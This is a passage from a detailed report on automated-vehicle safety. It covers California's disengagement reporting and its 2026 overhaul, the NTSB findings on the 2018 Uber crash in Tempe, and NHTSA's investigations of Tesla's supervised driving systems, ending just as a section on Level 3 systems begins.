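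The reports also leave out most of the automated driving the public encounters. Companies don't have to report disengagements in commercial service, where Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year running (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). Its supervised system is below Level 3, so the reports don't count the corrections its customers make every day.

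### Why the rate is a poor measure of safety

Companies could decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. In the early data, Bosch reported 2,067 disengagements in 1,918 miles and described all of them as planned tests. Waymo, by contrast, excluded takeovers that simulation showed to be unnecessary.

To check whether a takeover was needed, engineers replay the car's recording of the scene up to the moment when the driver took over, then remove the driver's action and let the software carry on. The other road users either repeat their recorded movements or follow a model of how people react. If the simulated car hits something or breaks a traffic rule, the takeover was needed. If nothing bad happens, Waymo leaves the event out of its report, according to Khan and colleagues. Google had already used this method in its first report, which included 69 takeovers started by the driver. In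 13 of them, the simulated car touched another object. Google included the other 56 because the car had done something else worrying, such as misreading a traffic light.

This is a reasonable way to separate caught errors from needless interventions. But the recording is a less reliable guide to what the software would have faced after the takeover, because everyone nearby was then responding to the human driver. In the Mountain View crash, engineers would have to guess whether the car behind would still have changed lanes if the prototype had braked later or less sharply. The company also runs the simulation and chooses what counts as a bad outcome, so outsiders see only the events that meet its criteria.

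The roads a company tests on affect its disengagement rate as much as the threshold does. Suppose a car needs ten takeovers per 10,000 miles in cities and one per 10,000 miles on motorways. If the company moves from 80% city driving to 20%, its overall rate falls from 8.2 to 2.8 without any change to the software. A similar shift could have affected the real data, since about 60% of disengagements happened on ordinary streets in 2022 and only 24% in 2023.

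The choice of cause label can also shift the blame. Two labels in Waymo's records fitted the Mountain View takeover, "recklessly behaving road user" and "incorrect behavior prediction". The fault lies with someone else under the first label and with the car under the second.

A published rate also gives companies a reason to discourage takeovers. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening. At 30 mph, each extra second takes the car another 13 metres towards whatever worried the driver. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues show that any company did this, but it is still a bad idea to reward companies for a safety figure that improves when test drivers take more risk. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) reports that developers also objected to the requirement, calling it neither relevant nor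 accurate as a measure of technical progress.

A low rate of car-started disengagements is not always a good sign, because giving up control is sometimes the right response. But giving up control can also be dangerous. In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down. A diagnostic check had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location and triggered the shutdown. If a test driver had been on board, the event might only have been recorded as a disengagement in an annual report.

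### What California changed in 2026

On 28 April 2026 California abolished disengagement reports. The industry had lobbied for this, arguing that collision rates are a better measure of safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts much of this argument, stating that the old reports mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now file several narrower reports, which California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists by permit type.

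| Report | What triggers it | Which cars it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction or degraded performance stops the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over | Tests with a driver; Level 3 cars in public use |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car is stuck in an active lane until someone at the scene or a remote driver moves it | Driverless tests; Level 4 and 5 cars in public use |
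| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | All tests |
| Collision | A crash that federal rules make reportable | All tests and public use |
| Mileage | Any automated driving on public roads | All tests and public use |

Monthly reports on tests began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on cars in public use were due by 30 September.

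The new forms fix some of the old faults. For a system failure, companies must give the time, the coordinates and a cause from a set list, which includes software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says that someone without technical training should be able to understand the description of the failure. When a car is immobilised, companies must now report how long it was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a car that gets moving again after remote advice doesn't count as immobilised, so these reports won't show how often cars need that help.

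The definition of a system failure may leave a larger gap. Suppose a test car fails to predict that a pedestrian will step out, and the driver takes over and brakes hard. Nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so the company could class the takeover as a precaution, although the regulator could reasonably answer that the car's performance was degraded. The stop would not be reported as a hard-braking event either, because that rule covers only braking in autonomous mode. The old rules required companies to report a takeover like this if it was needed for safety, but under the new rules there might be no public record of the error, even if the driver prevented a serious accident.

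## The Uber crash in Tempe: a test driver who did not take over in time

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver took over 0.02 seconds before the impact. Herzberg died at the scene and was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test vehicle.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The road was dry and had street lights, and Uber allowed night tests at up to 45 mph, so the car was within its operating conditions. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

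### From first detection to impact

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
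| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
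| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, hard braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alert sounded, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the impact only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

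The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a lane would follow that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software lost the record of her movement each time it reclassified her.

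The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian and used her speed, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not prepared the software for people crossing in such places, although it knew that they did. It used motorised dummies to train its test drivers to watch for them, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

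The system reported no fault during the trip. Its error was a performance limitation, and for more than five seconds it was also a silent failure, meaning that the system gave the test driver no warning.

### Why the car did not brake hard

When the system finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called *action suppression*, because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The driver could also take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

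After the delay, the system braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within its limits. The main limit was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If braking within those limits wasn't enough, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

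The delay probably mattered less than the failed predictions before it. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. A rough calculation suggests the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have done more, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

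Volvo later simulated its system in 20 versions of the crash, with small differences in how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

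### What the driver was doing

Vasquez was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

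Records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. But her lawyers said she was glancing at Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian*. She had first told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such use. If the lawyers were right, at least some of the distraction came from her work.

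The only warning Vasquez got came 0.2 seconds before impact, far less time than test drivers in California typically needed to respond to an alert. Volvo's simulation suggests that the company's collision warning, which was also switched off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver had to start braking hard about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, so this warning would have left about 1.4 seconds to react and might have helped even a distracted driver.

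### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Such a driver might not have noticed Herzberg at first, because the car was coming out of a long curve and drivers in a curve tend to watch their own lane. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car reached a straight stretch 243 feet from the crash site, and Herzberg had just entered the next lane.

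At 44 mph, the car covered about 65 feet per second and needed about 70 feet to stop, which left roughly 2.7 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The NTSB gives 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact. The NTSB's estimate is cautious because a braking car covers less ground each second as it slows.

The calculation depends on when a driver could have seen Herzberg. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and saw her from 637 feet. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. Tempe police tests also indicated that 85% of ordinary motorists would have seen Herzberg from 143 feet, according to Phoenix New Times. Police concluded that Vasquez could have stopped about 43 feet short of her, Heavy Duty Trucking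 reports.

Those two numbers fit the car's measured braking only if the driver reacts in about half a second, which is very fast. From 143 feet, a driver who took longer than about 1.1 seconds to react would still have hit Herzberg, though at a lower speed. The NTSB's more careful wording fits this evidence better than the police's description of the crash as "entirely avoidable", which The Star reported in *Uber driver was streaming Hulu show just before self-driving car crash* (2018).

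In *Death By Uber 3*, the human-factors analyst Marc Green makes a broader objection: the police relied on data from ordinary drivers, although people who passively watch a reliable machine become less alert and respond more slowly. The 2.7 seconds might therefore be enough for a driver but too short for someone supervising the car on her 73rd trip round the same loop.

### One driver instead of two

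When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Green's *Death By Uber 1* cites a Wired report that, a few days before the crash, an Uber supervisor asked for the second person back after cars with lone drivers kept returning damaged.

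Uber already had cameras facing its drivers but seldom checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Uber had no safety department or full-time safety manager at the time.

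The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

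In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that this conclusion contradicts the investigation's own analysis, which treats lapses in attention as a predictable result of the task. Green is right that Uber should have expected such lapses, but the driver looked down for a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds straight, which is more than an occasional lapse. Both the driver's choice to look away and Uber's lack of supervision were probably necessary for the crash, and Uber had more time to correct its part. A second person in the car or a few checks of the video of the driver could have exposed the problem weeks earlier.

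### The legal outcome

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision on charges to neighbouring Yavapai County. Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that did not explain why. Polk also wrote that the collision video probably didn't show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have been able to see. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

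Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as Reuters reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered how her conduct compared with the company's.

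### How people divide the blame

Experiments from the year before the crash suggest how a jury might have reacted. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) recruited Americans online and gave them short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. In most of the stories, one driver controlled the car while a second monitored it and could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales. The researchers combined the two ratings because they followed the same pattern.

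In the "missed intervention" stories, the first driver stays on course towards the pedestrian and the second does nothing, as happened in Tempe. The table gives the average ratings from the first study (786 participants) and the second (779). In the second study, some participants rated the car and others its maker.

| Who drives and who monitors | Study | Machine or maker | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
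| Machine drives, human monitors | 1 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 1 | 53 | 78 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 2 | 49 | 73 |
| One machine drives, another monitors | 1 | 68 and 69 | – |
| Machine drives alone | 2 | 76 | 33 |
| Human drives alone | 2 | 36 | 76 |

Participants blamed the human about as much for sharing control as for driving alone, but they blamed the machine much less when it shared control. In the second study, adding a human monitor reduced the machine's rating from 76 to 60. Leniency towards machines alone does not explain this, because when only the monitor made a mistake, by steering into the pedestrian, participants in the first study rated an erring human at 87 and an erring machine at 84. They also did not consider the machine less competent.

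In a third study, with 973 participants, the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The gap between human and machine largely disappeared, so the effect may be limited to cases with a clear mistake.

Awad and colleagues warn that juries may put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggest that national regulation may be necessary. This is plausible, but participants still gave the machine substantial blame, and they read simple stories rather than hearing evidence. None of the stories included a driver streaming on a phone or a company's decision to remove a second employee. The results can't explain why Arizona prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

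### What changed in test programmes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When it resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It had made several changes to the system:

- The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere.
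- The one-second suppression was gone, and the car would brake hard even if it could only reduce the force of an impact.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber changed its radar frequency and the two companies agreed which commands should take priority.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong in that scene, so the result doesn't show how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

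Uber also put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, so the company could correct inattention before the car made a mistake. The camera also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video afterwards. Owners of cars with supervised driving have no colleague or supervisor watching them.

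Other changes depended on the state. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two people or give a lone driver extra training. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. It was voluntary, but by late 2019 all six companies testing in Pennsylvania had two people in each car. Arizona had not changed its rules by then, so another company could still have tested there with a lone driver and no plan to keep that driver attentive.

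## Tesla's supervised driving: failures that come without a warning

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the most advanced driver-assistance system Tesla sells to private owners. It steers, brakes, changes lanes, stops at traffic lights and makes turns along a route the owner chooses, in cities and on motorways. Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the owner has to supervise it throughout. The owner's job is much the same as that of Uber's test driver in Tempe, except that Tesla's owners get no professional training and have no supervisor.

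NHTSA has opened two investigations into FSD. One concerns crashes in which the cameras had a poor view and the driver got a late warning or none. The other concerns illegal manoeuvres, such as driving through a red light.

### How the car judges its own eyesight

FSD relies on cameras alone. Newsday reports that other companies add lidar, which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has dismissed as unnecessary. A second type of sensor can expose an error in the first. If radar picks up a lorry that the cameras miss, the software can act on the disagreement. With only cameras, the software has to use the images themselves to assess whether they are clear enough, and in a hazy image, a road with a stopped car on it can look much like an empty one.

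Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise poor camera vision, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla has not published the design, but the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) suggest that software trained on examples of fog, glare and dust produces a confidence value for the current scene. When the value crosses a threshold, the car can apparently alert the driver or hand back control.

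A higher warning threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed failures. In an invented example, the cameras are badly impaired in 100 out of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive detector catches 90 of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the clear ones. The driver then gets about 1,000 false alerts along with the 90 real ones, and will probably learn to ignore them. If Tesla raises the threshold so that false alarms fall to 0.1% of clear minutes, the driver gets only about 100 false alerts, but the detector might now catch only 60 of the impaired minutes, so the number without a warning would rise from 10 to 40.

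NHTSA has asked Tesla about this trade-off. It asked for details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any effect on real detections. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message is less annoying when it is wrong, but a driver looking out of the side window won't notice it.

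### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the first stage of the visibility investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, which caused one death and one injury.

In November 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a 71-year-old woman in Rimrock, Arizona, who had got out of her car after a rear-end collision. The Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare and did not face charges, according to CBT News. A human supervisor is most useful when the human and the machine fail at different times. Low sun can impair both at once, so a driver who would catch most of the car's errors on a cloudy day may catch far fewer of those caused by glare.

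In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its vision was impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A rough calculation shows how little a late alert helps. At 60 mph, a car travels about 27 metres per second and needs about 51 metres to stop under hard braking. Suppose an alert sounds one second before the car reaches a stationary vehicle. A driver who reacts in 0.85 seconds, the average for California's test drivers after an alert, will slow the car by only about 2 mph before the impact. A driver who can see the vehicle from 100 metres away and doesn't wait for an alert has about 1.8 seconds to start braking and still stop in time.

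The driver can have much longer than that, because drivers can usually see fog or low sun well before any obstacle. A cautious owner could take over at the first sign of either. But NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that FSD was impaired, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. When a car keeps driving smoothly into fog, it is natural to assume that FSD can still detect what is ahead.

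Tesla's publicity encourages that assumption. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that the system "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said that FSD could drive in a whiteout.

Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. It later estimated that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. An update can affect a crash without preventing it, for example by giving a slightly earlier alert that still comes too late. Even if it had prevented all three, six would remain. NHTSA says its concerns cover the updated system as well as the original.

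Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting, which uses the raw readings from the camera's sensor, eliminates the problem of glare. It may well help, since ordinary image processing can discard detail in very bright scenes. But the technique can't recover light that fog or dust has blocked. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the technique or which cars had it.

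There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

### The investigation in late 2026

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA added six recent incidents to it.

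The July letter contains 24 requests. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring its view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks for Tesla's research on drivers' reaction times and a list of the activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is driving. Another request concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document isn't public, so it would be unwise to infer much from its suggestive title.

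Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, alerts to drivers and the radar document. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or obtained a recall since then.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The second investigation, PE25012, began in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Some cars drove through red lights, at least some of them after coming to a complete stop. Others moved into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt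 with the problem.

Most of the reports are owners' complaints, which may be mistaken. They are also a poor guide to how often the errors occur, because an owner who brakes in time has little reason to write to a regulator.

| | Lost vision (EA26002) | Wrong manoeuvre (PE25012) |
|---|---|---|
| Error | FSD loses or never finds the vehicle ahead | FSD runs a red light or enters the wrong lane |
| What the driver may notice first | Fog, dust or low sun, while the car drives as before | The car moving when it should stop, or steering the wrong way |
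| Warning from the car | None, or immediately before impact | None, according to some complaints |
| Time to act | Many seconds for a driver who distrusts the cameras; almost none for one who waits for a late alert | Often two or three seconds |

The estimate of two or three seconds comes from simple calculations. Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 40 mph. Gentle braking would have to start about 64 metres before the stop line, and hard braking about 23 metres before it. The car covers the 41 metres between those points in 2.3 seconds. In that time, the driver must notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it isn't going to, and brake. If the car instead pulls away from a stop at a normal rate, with crossing traffic eight metres ahead, the driver has about 2.5 seconds to start braking.

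An attentive driver can react that quickly, but loses some of the time waiting to see whether the car will handle the situation. FSD often brakes later or earlier than its owner would, and an owner who intervened at every difference would rarely be able to use it. When FSD moves into an oncoming lane, the driver has even less time to hesitate. If both cars are travelling at 40 mph and are 100 metres apart, they will meet in 2.8 seconds, and the driver has to steer back before then.

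NHTSA is investigating whether these manoeuvres happen too suddenly for a driver to supervise them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, beginning 30 seconds before the first violation, and asks whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. In February 2026, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some answers.

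### Why it is hard to watch a car that is usually right

People are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer jump round a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of double length. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was far duller than driving, but a supervising driver has a similar problem, because hardly any of the activity on the road calls for a correction.

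Trust makes the problem worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave 24 volunteers a flight-simulation task. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any it missed. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it kept changing. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to monitor the system, and they caught its failures easily. People seem to have checked less when the automation was predictable and they had something else to do. FSD drivers can face the same conditions, since the system is fairly predictable on a familiar commute and most drivers have a phone that can distract them.

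Studies on real roads have found similar results. In *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) filmed 20 volunteers who borrowed cars for a month. The ten who drove a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention while using the lane centring at the end of the month as at the start. Ten drivers is a small group, but the study followed the same people over time.

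In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) studied 290 occasions when owners took over from Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. Before taking over, drivers looked at the road less and took longer glances down and at the centre screen than they did afterwards. Drivers choose when to use Autopilot, so some of the difference may come from using it when the road seemed easy.

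The most worrying result for supervised driving comes from a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers who faced this test (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

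These drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking can't detect that expectation. The result also gives a rough value of 0.72 for *d*, the share of errors that a human catches in time, even though the drivers were alert, had recently received instructions and faced an obstacle in plain view. *d* would probably be lower in fog.

The expectation is common among owners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, surveyed regular users of three supervised systems in 2022. Of those users, 42% with Tesla's Autopilot, 53% with General Motors' Super Cruise and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Tesla's publicity can't be the whole explanation, since the share was higher among Super Cruise users.

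*Mode confusion* is a different problem, in which the driver is wrong about what the car is doing. In a Tesla, for example, the adaptive cruise control can stay on after the automatic steering has switched off. The driver feels the car holding its speed and may assume that it is also steering. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), on its earlier investigation of Autopilot, reports 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

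Pressing the accelerator can also override part of the automation. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding does not by itself show whether the driver was confused about which mode the car was in, pressed the wrong pedal or meant to accelerate.

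### The Autopilot recall

Tesla designed Autopilot mainly for motorways. It combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering (Autosteer). NHTSA investigated it from August 2021 to April 2024 and found 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 of these crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, about twice as long as a driver has to respond when FSD is running a red light. The main problem was therefore inattention, which Tesla's attention checks were too weak to prevent.

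In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles. In the defect report that NHTSA quotes, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use away from motorways or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

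NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, had the update by the end of 2025. But owners didn't have to use everything they installed. Tesla told NHTSA that owners could opt in to parts of the update and reverse other parts, according to Associated Press (2024).

NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 but opened a new query into the recall at the same time, because it doubted the remedy. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The 20 crashes prove little without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. The camera test is stronger evidence, but only for cars with the camera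 covered, where any improvement in the timing of the warnings seems to have been lost.

Even a camera with a clear view has limits. In 2024, IIHS published a study of 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention reminders, or roughly one every three miles. The longer the drivers used Autopilot, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder stopped. They had learned how to satisfy the system, but that did not necessarily make them better at supervising it.

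### Tesla's defence and its crash statistics

Tesla's first defense is that the driver is responsible. It tells owners that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. FSD also uses the cabin camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. This defense is reasonable when an owner sleeps at the wheel, but weaker when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, contradicts the company's warnings. Asked on X whether a driver could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another Musk post, also on NHTSA's list, promoted a video of a driver making espresso and leaning the seat back until the steering wheel was out of reach.

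Tesla also argues that FSD prevents crashes overall. In late 2025, it claimed that cars using FSD had about one-seventh as many major collisions per mile as the US average. Tesla is right to count collisions for the car and driver together, because that is how people use the system. A supervised system that makes many errors could still be safer than a human driving alone if its driver catches most of them.

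The comparison with the average car is much less convincing. The average American car is older than the average Tesla and often lacks automatic emergency braking. In Tesla's own figures, the gap is considerably smaller when FSD is compared with Teslas that people drive themselves with such features on. Owners also choose when to use FSD and may take over before the most difficult parts of a trip, so those miles count as human driving. A better test would compare the same owners in the same cars on the same roads, with FSD on and off.

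Senator Markey's office objects that Tesla's automatic reporting may miss the worst crashes, because a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends the data. This could especially affect the count of deaths. But if a fifth of severe crashes went unreported, the true number would be only 25% higher than the recorded one, far too little to explain a sevenfold gap. The choice of comparison group probably distorts the result more.

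Outsiders can't easily check individual crashes either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s that stopped completely in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla reported that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operating conditions. The system may have stopped for no reason or because the driver had become unresponsive. These explanations would call for very different remedies, but the public reports don't show which is correct.

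*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem of redacted records. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

Tesla began giving some owners a new version, FSD V15, in November 2026. Its display shows where the car intends to turn, which might give a driver earlier notice of a wrong manoeuvre, although reading it means looking away from the road. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla says critical interventions have fallen 25-fold but gives no baseline. For an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year and used to intervene once every 100 miles, such a fall would cut interventions from 120 a year to about five. The car would be much better, but its owner would have to keep watching the road for more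 than two months, on average, between the times they needed to intervene.

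## Level 3 driving: cars that ask the driver to take over

Unlike a Tesla owner, the driver of a Level 3 car may watch a film or answer email until the car asks them to take over. The best-documented Level 3 system is Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz launched in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. It drives in dense motorway traffic, at up to 95 km/h in Germany and about 60 km/h in the United States, according to Carscoops.

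In Europe, Japan and many other countries, such a system needs approval under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation covers systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The United States does not apply it, but the American version of Drive Pilot follows much the same sequence.

### What triggers a request

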